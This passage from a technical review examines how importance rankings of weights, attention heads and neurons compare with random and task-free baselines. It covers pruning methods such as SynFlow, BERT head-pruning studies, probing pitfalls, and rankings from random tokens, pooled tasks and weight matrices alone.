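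There is also no single correct set of layer shares. With 73.8% of ResNet-20's weights removed, SynFlow had removed less than 30% of the weights in the early layers and GraSP more than 60%. Yet the best and worst early pruning methods were less than a point apart. Su and colleagues found that the choice of layer shares made a much larger difference at 98% removal, so the shares probably matter most when few weights are left.

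### Rankings made after training

The result changes once the network has been trained. Magnitude pruning can remove 73.8% of a trained ResNet-20's weights and still match the full network's accuracy after retraining. When Frankle and colleagues shuffled the masks within each layer, they could remove only 49% and still match that accuracy. The difference comes from the choice of weights within layers.

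The other methods gave less uniform results. The table shows what shuffling did on the three networks that Frankle and colleagues tested both before and after training:

| Ranking | Pruning before training | Pruning after training |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | No harm | Clear harm |
| SNIP | No harm | Little or none on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, more on ResNet-18 |
| GraSP | No harm | Little effect, with some harm on ResNet-18 at extreme levels |
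| SynFlow | No harm, sometimes a gain | A gain on ResNet-20, harm on the other two at high levels |

The choice of weights starts to matter early in training. For magnitude pruning on ResNet-20, shuffling began to do harm after about 5,000 training steps, or 8% of the full schedule.

Su and colleagues also found a method that depends on more than the number of weights kept in each layer. *Learning-rate rewinding* prunes a trained network by magnitude and retrains the surviving weights from their trained values. Instead of applying the full shuffle, they kept the mask and shuffled only the surviving values within each layer. With 90% of the weights removed, this lowered ResNet32's accuracy from 94.14% to 92.38%, about the level of a lottery ticket (92.61%). They argue that a method harmed by this milder test would also be harmed by the full shuffle. That is plausible, but the milder test shows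 only that the trained values need to stay in their original positions. The shuffled masks of Frankle and colleagues are better evidence that it matters which positions are kept.

Frankle and colleagues did not identify why pruning at initialization is so insensitive to the choice of weights. A simple explanation is that all the weights in an untrained layer are random draws from the same distribution, so there is little to tell them apart. Still, it is possible to choose well that early. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) repeated the shuffle on an image classifier (ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10) with a newer method, including a version that prunes at initialization. The networks this method selected consistently beat their shuffled versions, especially when few weights remained.

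The pruning results show that a ranking can clearly beat uniform random draws while containing no useful information about individual components. Rankings of heads and neurons usually come from trained networks, though, which makes them more like the case where shuffling does harm. The pruning results are therefore no reason to assume that a head ranking only captures how many heads to select from each layer.

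### SynFlow, a ranking without data

SynFlow is a task-free ranking in the strict sense, because it uses neither images nor labels. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, replace every weight with its absolute value, feed in an input made entirely of ones, and add up the outputs. For a simple network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, this sum is

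R = 1ᵀ |W_L| ··· |W₂| |W₁| 1

where 1 is a vector of ones. A weight's score is

s_i = w_i · ∂R/∂w_i

with w_i taken as positive. In such a network, R is the sum over all paths from input to output of the product of the weights along each path, and a weight's score is the part of R that passes through it.

For example, take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The weights into the first neuron are 1 and 2, and those into the second are 3 and 1. The weights from the two neurons to the output are 0.5 and 2. The four paths have products 0.5, 1, 6 and 2, so R is 9.5. These products are also the scores of the four first-layer weights, while the output weights score 1.5 and 8. The first-layer weight of 2 scores 1 because it leads to the weaker output connection, and the weight of 1 into the second neuron scores 2 because it leads to the stronger one. Magnitude pruning would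 rank these two weights the other way round.

The scores add up to 9.5 in both layers. Tanaka and colleagues prove that, for a general class of gradient-based scores, every layer of a simple fully connected network without bias terms has the same total. The average score in a layer is therefore inversely proportional to the number of weights in it. In the example, the average is 2.375 in the layer with four weights and 4.75 in the layer with two. SNIP and GraSP use slightly different scores, but the researchers found nearly the same relationship in VGG-19.

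This can make a global ranking fail badly. Suppose one layer has 1,000 weights, another has 10, and the scores in each add up to 100. The average scores are 0.1 and 10. If a researcher keeps the top ten weights overall, they will probably all come from the small layer, leaving the large layer with none. No signal can pass through, so the network cannot learn. Tanaka and colleagues call this *layer-collapse*. At 98% removal, a lottery ticket on VGG19 can lose an entire layer, which explains the 10% accuracies in the first table. Guessing among ten classes gives the same accuracy.

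Uniform random pruning removes every weight from the smallest layer first, while SNIP and GraSP first empty the layer with the most weights. Magnitude pruning at initialization first empties the widest layer, because wide layers are normally initialized with smaller weights.

SynFlow avoids collapse by pruning in 100 rounds and recomputing the scores after each one. To reach 1% of the original weights, it removes about 4.5% of the remaining weights in each round. When a large layer shrinks, the same total is divided among fewer weights, so their average score rises and later rounds take more from other layers. Tanaka and colleagues prove that positive scores with equal layer totals avoid collapse whenever possible if they are recomputed often enough. In tests on 12 combinations of network and dataset, SynFlow gave the best accuracy once fewer than about 3% of the weights remained.

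Recomputing the scores can also lead SynFlow to remove whole neurons. When a neuron loses an incoming weight, fewer paths run through its outgoing weights, so their scores fall and the next rounds are likely to remove them too. On ResNet-18, SynFlow removed 69% of the neurons entirely at a pruning level where SNIP removed 32%. Shuffling SynFlow's masks reduced this to 3.5%, which Frankle and colleagues connect to the accuracy gains that shuffling sometimes brought. On a modified ResNet-18, SynFlow was no better than random pruning until they shuffled its masks, which improved it dramatically. SynFlow's choice of weights within layers can therefore be worse than random, even when the number of weights it keeps in each layer is useful.

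### Scores from different layers

A global ranking assumes that equal scores mean equal importance in every layer. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a case where this assumption reversed the conclusion. They ranked neurons in small fully connected image classifiers by mutual information, which here measures how much a neuron's being active or inactive reveals about the image's class. They removed neurons cumulatively from the trained networks, without retraining, and averaged the results for handwritten digits over 50 networks per setting.

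When neurons were ranked across the whole network, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. The effect was severe in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Taken at face value, this result suggests that informative neurons are unimportant, as Morcos and colleagues had concluded in an earlier study.

First-layer neurons detect general features that individually carry little information about the class, so they made up almost all of the bottom of the global ranking. But the second layer needs those features to build its own, more informative ones, so removing the first-layer neurons destroyed the input to every layer above. Losing some second-layer neurons matters less because many of them are redundant.

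When Amjad and colleagues ranked each layer separately, the relationship generally reversed. Removing the least informative neurons did less damage than random removal, and removing the most informative did more. This is an instance of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The pattern was weaker in networks with sigmoid activations or batch normalization. The researchers advise against comparing these scores across layers.

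Differences between layers can be worth keeping in a ranking. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer of an untrained network starting weights with the same variance, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning. The differences in scale between layers had been the only useful information in the magnitude ranking. Whether to remove such differences depends on whether they reflect how much the layers matter or only how the score is calculated.

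Researchers can compare raw scores globally, rescale the scores in each layer before comparing them, or take a fixed number from each layer. These rules can produce very different top-k lists from the same scores. Suppose layer A has components with scores 8, 7, 5 and 4, layer B has 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a researcher wants the top four:

| Rule | From layer A | From layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 4 | 0 |
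| Scores divided by the layer's average | 3 | 1 |
| Same number from each layer | 2 | 2 |

Dividing by the averages (6 and 1) moves B's best component from fifth place to first. This is right if B's scores are low because of how the method works, but wrong if nothing in B matters much, because even an unimportant layer has a component that scores above its neighbours. Taking the same number of components from each layer makes the depth profile flat, so it can no longer show where in the network a skill is.

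The selection rule can also build in the depth profile in other ways. In *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) look for "perception heads" in models that handle images and text. They count a head only if it gives at least 22% of its attention to the image and is in one of the first seven layers. This excludes deeper heads even if they attend mostly to the image, so the list is not evidence that perception happens early.

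Su and colleagues created *hybrid tickets* by using the random tickets' formula to set how many weights each layer keeps and magnitude to choose which ones. They then retrained the remaining weights from their trained values. On VGG19 with 98% of the weights removed, this gave 93.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while one global magnitude ranking followed by the same retraining gave 10%. With 90% removed, no layer was close to empty, and the global ranking did slightly better (94.14% against 94.00%).

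## BERT: random orders that match or beat the ranking

Between 2020 and 2023, studies of BERT and similar language models found several cases where a random selection of heads or neurons did about as well as one based on an importance ranking, or better. One possible explanation is redundancy, which would mean that any large enough selection performs well. Another is that most of these studies train something after choosing the components, and this training can make up for a poor choice, much as retraining in ROAR let classifiers recover from the loss of random pixels. A random selection should do well before any further training if redundancy is the whole explanation, but only afterwards if training is responsible.

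### Good, random and bad subnetworks

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, measured performance at both points. They fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on nine tasks from GLUE, a collection of English tests such as judging whether a film review is positive. They scored the heads with Michel and colleagues' gradient method, which they extended to MLP blocks. In each round they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and one MLP block, and they continued as long as BERT kept 90% of its performance.

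The surviving components form the "good" subnetwork, which usually held more than half of the model. A random subnetwork of the same size draws its components from the whole model. The "bad" subnetwork takes the removed components and adds random survivors until it reaches the same size. The good subnetwork therefore overlaps with the other two. If it has 55% of the model's components, it contains about 55% of the random subnetwork's components and 18% of the bad one's (10 out of 55).

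The researchers tested each subnetwork straight after pruning. They then reset its weights to their values before fine-tuning, fine-tuned it alone and tested it again. They also repeated the experiment with individual weights ranked by magnitude. These are averages over eight tasks, with five runs of each, calculated from Prasanna and colleagues' published scores:

| Subnetwork | Heads and MLP blocks, pruned only | Heads and MLP blocks, retrained | Single weights, pruned only | Single weights, retrained |
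|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Bad | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The full model averages 0.82, and always giving the most common answer would score 0.40. The averages combine accuracies and correlations, as GLUE's own average does. They leave out the ninth task, WNLI, because its training and test sets contain similar sentences with opposite labels.

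For heads and MLP blocks, the good subnetworks outscored the random ones by 0.15 before retraining but by only 0.03 after. Random subnetworks scored higher on two of the eight tasks. The researchers chose the good subnetworks on the same data they used for testing, which favours those subnetworks and makes the near-tie more striking. The scores vary a lot between runs, though. On one task, the good subnetworks averaged 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.23.

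For single weights, the ranking still beat random selection by 0.19 after retraining. This lead probably comes mostly from which weights the ranking keeps within each block, because magnitude pruning removed between 42% and 57% of the weights in every block, and a uniform random draw would spread its removals in much the same way. This agrees with the results for trained image classifiers, where shuffling a magnitude ranking within each layer made it worse. Random selection may do so much better with whole components because removing random heads leaves the other heads intact, while removing random weights damages every head.

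The ranking of heads and MLP blocks matters more when fewer of them remain. Prasanna and colleagues also built much smaller subnetworks from the components that survived pruning in all five runs, which for most tasks made up 10% to 26% of the model. After retraining, these subnetworks averaged 0.73 on the eight tasks, against 0.58 for random subnetworks that excluded those components. Most of this gap comes from two tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical (0.49 against 0.15) and rating how similar two sentences are (0.80 against 0.12).

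The paper emphasises that on six of the nine tasks, the random and bad subnetworks did nearly as well as the good ones. We can learn little about the ranking from three of those ties, on MRPC, RTE and WNLI, because even the small good subnetwork scored at most three points above the rate for always giving the most common answer.

### Redundancy or retraining

Retraining closed most of the gap partly because the bad subnetwork started from pretrained weights. Prasanna and colleagues also gave BERT random starting weights, cut it to the size of the bad subnetwork and trained it on the tasks. It averaged 0.52 over the nine tasks, compared with 0.67 for the bad subnetwork and 0.42 for always giving the most common answer. Training on the task therefore accounts for about 0.10 of the bad subnetwork's lead over the most common answer, and the remaining 0.15 depends on pretrained weights. Even low-ranked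 parts of BERT are a useful starting point for learning, which is a form of redundancy, though a weaker one than already being able to do the task.

Different heads also survived pruning in runs that differed only in the random starting values of the final classification layer. Agreement between the five runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.15 and 0.32. Most heads had low importance scores, so pruning could have removed many of them in a different order with about equal success.

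The good subnetworks for different tasks overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. For instance, an average of 89.4 heads survived for MRPC and 85.2 for QNLI, and the two sets shared 57.4. Independent random draws of those sizes from the 144 heads would share 89.4 × 85.2 / 144, or 52.9. Across all 28 pairs of the eight tasks, the overlap exceeded chance by about four heads on average. Without this comparison, an analyst could easily mistake the fact that two tasks share more than half of their heads for evidence of shared skills.

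*Know What You Don't Need* (2020) shows how unequal training can make a random order beat an importance ranking. Its random baseline removes heads before fine-tuning, so the remaining heads can adapt. Pruning a fine-tuned BERT by importance, without further training, did worse overall than this baseline. When the importance-pruned model was also retrained, most of its results were better than the baseline's. The first comparison therefore reflects the difference in training as well as the choice of heads. Head-pruning papers, including *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), still use random baselines. For a fair comparison, the randomly pruned model needs the same training as the model pruned by importance.

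Many different sets of BERT's heads can be removed, but a random set is usually far from the best choice. In *Pruning Attention Heads of Transformer Models Using A* Search* (2021), a search algorithm removed 96 heads within a fixed performance budget on a dataset of Amazon reviews. In 100 random trials with the same budget, about 30 heads could typically be removed, and removing more than 80 almost never worked.

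### Pruning by location

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, asked whether researchers could ignore importance when pruning. They zeroed random heads in BERT and in a translation model, each with 144 heads, and then fine-tuned the models. They averaged each result over three random draws.

The translation model scored 28 to 29 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and lost at most 0.15 points with 60% of its heads removed. BERT's average accuracy on four GLUE tasks fell by 0.9 points with half its heads removed and by 7.0 points with 90% removed.

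Budhraja and colleagues then tested pruning rules based on a head's layer. An earlier study had found that the important heads of a translation model lie in the lower layers of self-attention (within one text) and the higher layers of cross-attention (from the translation to the source text). At five levels of pruning, they removed heads either mainly from those layers or mainly from the others. Sparing the supposedly important layers gave a better score at three levels and a worse one at two. The difference never exceeded 0.40 BLEU, and scores after pruning random heads had a standard deviation of about 0.2.

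Budhraja and colleagues also cut one type of attention more heavily than the others. The earlier study had rated the encoder's self-attention, which reads the source text, as the least important type, but cutting it most heavily was not the best choice at any of the four levels tested. They write that each of the three types was the best to cut at least once, but in their published scores the decoder's self-attention was best three times and cross-attention once.

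In BERT, they removed all the heads from selected layers and left the MLP blocks in place. These are the average accuracies on the four tasks for different ways of removing half the heads:

| Heads removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.86% |
| Random half | 88.99% |
| Odd-numbered layers | 88.73% |
| Top three and bottom three layers | 88.25% |
| Even-numbered layers | 87.26% |
| Top six layers | 87.24% |
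| Bottom six layers | 86.98% |
| Middle six layers | 86.37% |

The random half did at least as well as every rule, although its lead over the best two is within the variation between draws. A random draw has the advantage of leaving about six heads in every layer, whereas each rule removes all attention from six layers.

Location did sometimes matter, as removing the middle layers was worse than removing the same number split between the top and bottom in 14 of 16 comparisons. Budhraja and colleagues conclude that it is better to keep the middle layers and avoid removing consecutive ones. These two rules are hard to separate, because the middle layers form a single unbroken run, unlike the split layers. Among the unbroken runs of six in the table, removing the middle one scores only 0.6 to 0.9 points lower than removing the others, but splitting the removal between the two ends scores 1.9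 points higher than removing the middle run. More than half of the apparent harm from removing the middle layers may therefore come from removing consecutive layers. The evidence for removing alternating layers is also mixed, since removing the even-numbered ones was no better than removing the top six.

Because the researchers fine-tuned every pruned model, their results do not establish whether the removed components were redundant or the model relearned what they did. They also tested rules about layers, not a ranking of individual heads. Their results show that someone who plans to retrain a pruned model gains little from knowing which layers other studies found important.

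### Swapping probes and rankings

Training can also distort an evaluation that leaves the network unchanged. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is singular or plural. The probe can then be used to rank neurons by how much each helps with the prediction. Researchers usually test such a ranking by giving the same probe only the top k neurons and measuring its accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) argued that this test confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe.

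They separated the two by giving each probe the other's ranking. The linear probe ranks neurons by the size of the weights it learns for them. The Gaussian probe models each neuron's values as a bell curve and ranks neurons by repeatedly adding the one that helps most. The researchers tested both probes with seven rankings: the linear and Gaussian rankings, a third called Probeless, the reverse of each of these three, and a random order. The neurons here are the 768 numbers that represent a word at a given layer, not the units inside an MLP block.

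The experiment covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In almost half of them, all three rankings beat the random order and the random order beat all three reversed rankings. In the others, the choice of probe could outweigh the ranking:

- In one group, the Gaussian probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the linear probe with its own ranking.
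- In the other group, the Gaussian probe modelled the data badly, and the linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its own.

When the probe stayed the same, the random order usually fell between a ranking and its reverse. The cases where a random order beat a ranking therefore came from comparing different probes. Among these studies, those cases most clearly support the second explanation, that the evaluation method accounts for the results.

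Antverg and Belinkov traced part of the Gaussian probe's success to memorisation. They measured *selectivity*, the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy when each word is assigned a random label. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 70% on the random ones has a selectivity of 20 points and has clearly memorised many words. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one with every ranking. Memorising helps especially with parts of speech, because classes such as pronouns contain few words.

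The probes were not always most accurate with their own rankings either. When few neurons were used, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking, which testing it only on its own ranking would not have revealed.

### A ranking without a probe

Probeless avoids training altogether. For each value z of a property, such as singular or plural, it averages neuron i over all words with that value to get q_i(z). The neuron's score is the sum of the differences between these averages:

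r_i = Σ_{z,z′} |q_i(z) − q_i(z′)|

Suppose three neurons average 0.2, 1.0 and −0.5 on singular words and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 on plural words. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0, so Probeless ranks the third neuron first. Probeless needs labels, so it is not a task-free ranking. It also ignores how much a neuron varies within each group, so it favours neurons with generally large values.

To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked ones and observed which word the model predicted. When they set neurons to zero, the rankings gave nearly the same results. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at the two later layers, without increasing the error rate. In some cases, a reversed ranking gave better results than the original. These results are evidence of redundancy, and retraining cannot explain them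 because neither the model nor a probe was trained after the ablation.

The rankings did separate when the researchers instead moved each selected neuron towards its average for another value, for example from masculine to feminine, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. Moving 50 neurons chosen by Probeless for Spanish gender changed 37% of predictions to a different form of the correct word, while zeroing the same neurons produced no such changes. With this intervention, all the rankings beat the random order, and the reversed rankings had no effect. A tie under ablation can therefore mean that ablation is too insensitive to reveal a difference between rankings.

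Probeless did best in most of these tests, but the intervention favours it. The intervention moves each neuron by an amount that depends on the difference between two group averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by the same difference. Its top neurons therefore move furthest, while those at the top of its reversed ranking hardly move. The result is good evidence that these neurons can change the model's output, but weaker evidence that Probeless best identifies the neurons the model normally uses.

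### Meaningless relations as a control

Heads can also rank highly through memorisation. In *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) ranked heads in BERT and the related model RoBERTa by how well each finds grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its subject. Many highly ranked heads linked words that often occur together, whether or not the words were grammatically related.

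The researchers made two control datasets. In the first, they replaced one word of the pair with another of its forms, such as "introduction" for "introduced", which makes the sentence ungrammatical but keeps most of its meaning. In the second, they paired a word with a random unrelated word from the sentence and labelled the pair as a relation. They then lowered the weight of heads that ranked highly on these controls.

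The table shows how often BERT's top five heads placed the labelled word among their first three guesses. These results use the simplest scoring method, which follows the head's strongest attention:

| Test pairs | Ranking without controls | Ranking with both controls |
|---|---|---|
| Real relations | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| Real relations between words that rarely occur together | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| One word in the wrong form (lower is better) | 67.8% | 53.4% |
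| Unrelated words (lower is better) | 18.2% | 10.2% |

The controls selected heads that were better at identifying relations between unfamiliar word pairs and less likely to link unrelated words. Even so, the chosen heads did almost as well on ungrammatical sentences as on real relations. The word-form control may also be too strict. A head that correctly finds subjects by position or meaning could still link the two words after one changes form, and the control would then wrongly lower its rank.

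Ma and colleagues also compared two families of scoring methods, one that uses the attention directly and one that masks a word and measures how the attention changes. Without controls, the two families' rankings correlated weakly or not at all in BERT (Spearman correlations between −0.01 and 0.25), and the highest correlation in RoBERTa was 0.49. With controls, the correlations rose by at least 0.10 in BERT and 0.14 in RoBERTa. Some of this gain may come from penalising both rankings with the same control sentences, so it does not prove that the new rankings are more accurate.

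Controls also made the depth profiles more consistent. The top heads were concentrated in the middle layers either way, but the rankings without controls also favoured the lowest layers more often. The researchers suggest that heads there respond more to particular words. They split the test sentences into nine subsets by length, number of clauses and distance between the related words, and ranked the heads on each. Correlations between these rankings and the overall one ranged from 0.22 to 0.38 without controls and from 0.75 to 0.96 with them. A depth profile from a single collection of text may therefore partly reflect the kind of sentences in that collection.

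## Rankings made without the task: random tokens, weights alone and pooled tasks

Ma and colleagues made their control sentences by altering the task's own sentences, but a task-free ranking does not use the task at all. Researchers have made such rankings from random tokens, from weights alone and by averaging over other tasks. Comparing a task's ranking with any of these can show how much of it, including its depth profile, would have appeared without the task.

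### Scores from random tokens

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, ranked the heads of OPT-66B both with and without task data. OPT-66B is an older open language model with 4,608 heads (64 layers of 72). They studied *in-context learning*, a model's ability to do a task from the text of its prompt, without changing its weights. The prompt may include worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot).

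The random-token scores look for induction heads. One score measures how well a head finds what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which the researchers call *prefix matching*:

1. Discard the most common 4% and the least common 4% of the vocabulary, and draw L different tokens at random from the rest.
2. Repeat this sequence four times and run the model on the result.
3. At each token from the second repetition onwards, add up the attention that the head gives to tokens that directly followed earlier occurrences of the current token.
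4. Average over these 3L positions, and then over 100 sequences with L between 25 and 223.

If a sequence begins "cup, river, seven" and "cup" appears again later, the head's score counts any attention it then gives to the earlier "river". A head that attended only to such tokens would score 1, and one that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01.

The second score measures copying. Bansal and colleagues feed a random sequence of tokens without repetitions directly through a single head and convert the output into a value for every token in the vocabulary. At each position, they take the values of the tokens that the head could attend to, subtract the average and set negative results to zero. The score is the share of the remaining total that belongs to the token with the most attention. If four tokens have values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, this leaves 0.15 and 0.05 for the first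 two and zero for the others. A head that attended most to the first token would score 0.75.

Random tokens remove topic, grammar and memorised phrases, but finding and copying a repeated token is itself a small task. Prefix matching is therefore task-free for reading comprehension, but hardly for the copying task in Huang's study, where the prompts also repeat arbitrary words.

In OPT-66B, the heads with high prefix-matching scores are in layer 31 and above, and most heads with high copying scores are in layer 41 and above. A different score can rank heads in another part of the network highest. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also used repeated random tokens, in GPT-2 small, but scored heads by how much each token attends to itself, and the top ten heads were mainly in early layers. A researcher who uses random tokens as a reference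 therefore has to state which score produced the ranking.

### Task importance of the random-token heads

For the task rankings, Bansal and colleagues used a gradient score similar to that of Michel and colleagues, on 14 datasets of question answering, commonsense reasoning and language understanding. When they removed heads starting with the least important, average accuracy changed little until about 70% were gone. They did not test removing heads in random order, so this result shows that many heads are dispensable but not that the ranking is good at finding them.

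They added up the prefix-matching scores of all heads and measured how much of this total remained as they pruned the least important heads. Much of it remained after they removed 20% of the heads, and it declined sharply only after 40%. They did not calculate what share of the task importance belongs to induction heads.

Removing 20% of the heads at random removes 20% of the total score on average, so the expected curve for random pruning is a straight line from 100% to zero. The prefix-matching total fell slowly at first and steeply later, which put it above this line, so the important heads have higher prefix-matching scores than average. The copying total fell quickly and steadily from the start, which is much closer to what random pruning would produce, so copying scores may have little to do with importance in this model.

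Depth could explain some of the overlap for prefix matching. If many of the least important heads are in early layers, where prefix-matching scores are low, pruning them would preserve the total prefix-matching score even if importance and prefix matching were unrelated within each layer. Shuffling the importance scores within layers and redrawing the curve would test this without running the model again.

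Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, offer another explanation. They study *function-vector heads*, whose outputs compactly represent the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate. To score a head, they average its output over prompts with correct examples, then insert this average while the model processes prompts with shuffled example answers. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.

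Yin and Steinhardt found that, in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, ablating the top induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads. But when they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, ablating induction heads had an effect comparable to random ablation in models above 1 billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they spared the top induction heads. Most of the apparent importance of induction heads therefore came from heads that scored highly on both measures. The same could be true of OPT-66B, although it is far larger than any model they tested.

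Yin and Steinhardt conclude that induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct, partly because the top 2% lists share no heads in seven of the 12 models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in a model with 1,024 heads, where each list has 20, two random lists would also share none about two-thirds of the time. The scores are more informative. In most of the models, the function-vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two rankings are clearly related.

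### Pooled tasks

Bansal and colleagues also built an *aggregate ranking* by averaging each head's importance over the K = 14 datasets:

I_pool(h) = (1/K) Σ_t I_t(h)

The resulting order ranks heads higher if they matter for many tasks. It correlated positively with each task's ranking, and the single-task rankings all correlated positively with one another (p < 0.01 in every case). With 4,608 heads, however, any rank correlation above about 0.04 passes that threshold, so the size of the correlations matters more than their significance.

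Correlations between tasks can be judged against correlations within a task. Rankings for the same task with zero, one and five examples in the prompt correlated at only 0.37 to 0.41 on average. The lowest correlation between two tasks that Bansal and colleagues discuss is 0.13, between ReCoRD (a reading-comprehension test) and each of two commonsense tests, COPA and Winogrande. This is low, but still about a third of the average correlation within a task.

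The researchers then pruned the model for one task using another task's ranking. In the zero-shot setting, accuracy on COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD hardly changed until half of the heads were removed, whichever ranking they used. When 70% were removed, pruning by the ReCoRD ranking sharply reduced accuracy on COPA and Winogrande. The lowest-ranked heads for ReCoRD are therefore dispensable for the other two tasks as well, but some middle-ranked heads are not. With five examples in the prompt, the difference between rankings faded.

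Bansal and colleagues instead emphasise how much the rankings share, reporting that the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD overlap with those for COPA by 71% and with those for Winogrande by 76%. These figures are hard to reconcile with a rank correlation of 0.13. Two random lists of that length would share about 30% of their heads, and a correlation of 0.13 would normally raise this to about 36%. At the same correlation, the bottom 70% of the two rankings would overlap by about 72%, so the published figures may describe those heads instead.

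The aggregate ranking worked well on the tasks that went into it. At 70% pruning, it even preserved accuracy on ReCoRD better than ReCoRD's own ranking did. But a pooled ranking that includes the target task is not task-free, because the target's data helped to produce it. If 14 tasks had uncorrelated scores with equal variance, each task's scores would still correlate with the average at 1/√14, or about 0.27, because they are part of it.

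Leaving the target out repairs this, and needs no new runs of the model:

I_without t(h) = (K · I_pool(h) − I_t(h)) / (K − 1)

If a head averages 2 over the 14 tasks but scores 15 on the target, its average over the other 13 is (28 − 15)/13 = 1, so leaving out the target halves its pooled score. Tasks closely related to the target should also be left out. The pool contains both the easy and the challenge versions of ARC, a set of science questions, so leaving out only one would keep much of the same information. Tasks with large gradients can also dominate an average of raw scores, but researchers can avoid this by averaging ranks.

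Bansal and colleagues tested the aggregate ranking on two datasets outside the pool. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, it came within one or two percentage points of the task's own ranking. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, it did noticeably worse. The LAMBADA result is the better evidence that a task's own data can add useful information to the aggregate ranking, since the pool did not include that task.

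### Weights alone

A ranking can also be made without any input. SynFlow ranks individual weights in image classifiers this way, and Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, rank the attention heads of language models. Their ranking is meant to separate *retrieval heads*, which need to search a long text, from *streaming heads*, which need only its beginning and the most recent tokens.

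A head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. The matrices W_Q and W_K produce these vectors, so the way a head matches tokens depends on their product:

M_h = W_Kᵀ W_Q

A singular value decomposition splits M_h into separate matching directions, and each singular value σ_k gives the strength of one direction. Yang and colleagues turn the strengths into shares and calculate the *effective rank*:

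p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.56 because one direction dominates. The researchers treat heads with a low effective rank as retrieval heads, on the idea that a few strong directions let a head attend to particular content anywhere in the text. In Qwen2.5-7B, heads with a lower effective rank tended to attend further back.

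M_h is large (3,584 by 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B), but its nonzero singular values can be computed from a 128 by 128 matrix, so the ranking takes little compute. In these models, several heads share one set of keys. Yang and colleagues average the effective ranks within each such group and rank the groups within each layer. The lowest half keep full attention, while the rest can attend only to the first 128 and the last 256 tokens. This is milder than ablation because the restricted heads can still attend to nearby text.

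The researchers compared this order with a random choice of heads and with the reversed order, which gives full attention to the heads with the *highest* effective rank. These are the average scores on LongBench, a collection of 21 long-text tasks:

| Heads that keep full attention | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.94 | 39.10 | 48.65 |
| Half with the lowest effective rank | 34.95 | 38.78 | 47.55 |
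| Random half (average) | 25.57 | 29.53 | 30.89 |
| Half with the highest effective rank | 23.52 | 21.45 | 23.31 |

The effective-rank order, which uses no text, beat the random choice by 9 to 17 points. On all three models, it also beat DuoAttention, a method that learns from data which heads need full attention. A task-free ranking can therefore be hard to beat, and a task's ranking that does worse than one is not necessarily worthless.

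The strength of this task-free baseline depends on the formula. On Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues tried three other scores calculated from the same matrix. Ranking heads by the matrix's overall size gave 40.05, and ranking them by its strongest direction gave 39.59. The *stable rank*, a different measure of how many directions matter, gave 32.46, barely above the random choice, so it would have been a much easier baseline to beat. Choosing a formula because it does best on the target task also makes the ranking depend on that task.

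The advantage also depends on the task. On LongBench's artificial retrieval tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.95 with the effective-rank order, 31.83 with the random choice and 8.84 with the reversed order. On code completion, the corresponding scores were 54.58, 52.88 and 47.84, while the full model scored 52.79. On MMLU, which has short prompts, accuracy stayed at about 60% even when every head was restricted, so no ranking could have beaten another.

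A head's weights show only part of what it does. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) used another measure of the query-key matrix to tell apart kinds of heads in GPT-2. The measure distinguished heads that attend to the previous token, with a rank correlation of −0.63, but the correlation was only −0.30 on a Llama model. The researchers had wrongly predicted in advance that induction heads would look directional, like previous-token heads. Induction heads use information that an earlier head has written, so their own matrices look as if they simply match similar content. None of the query-key measures was related to copying, which depends on a different set of weights.

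### The reversed order as a third control

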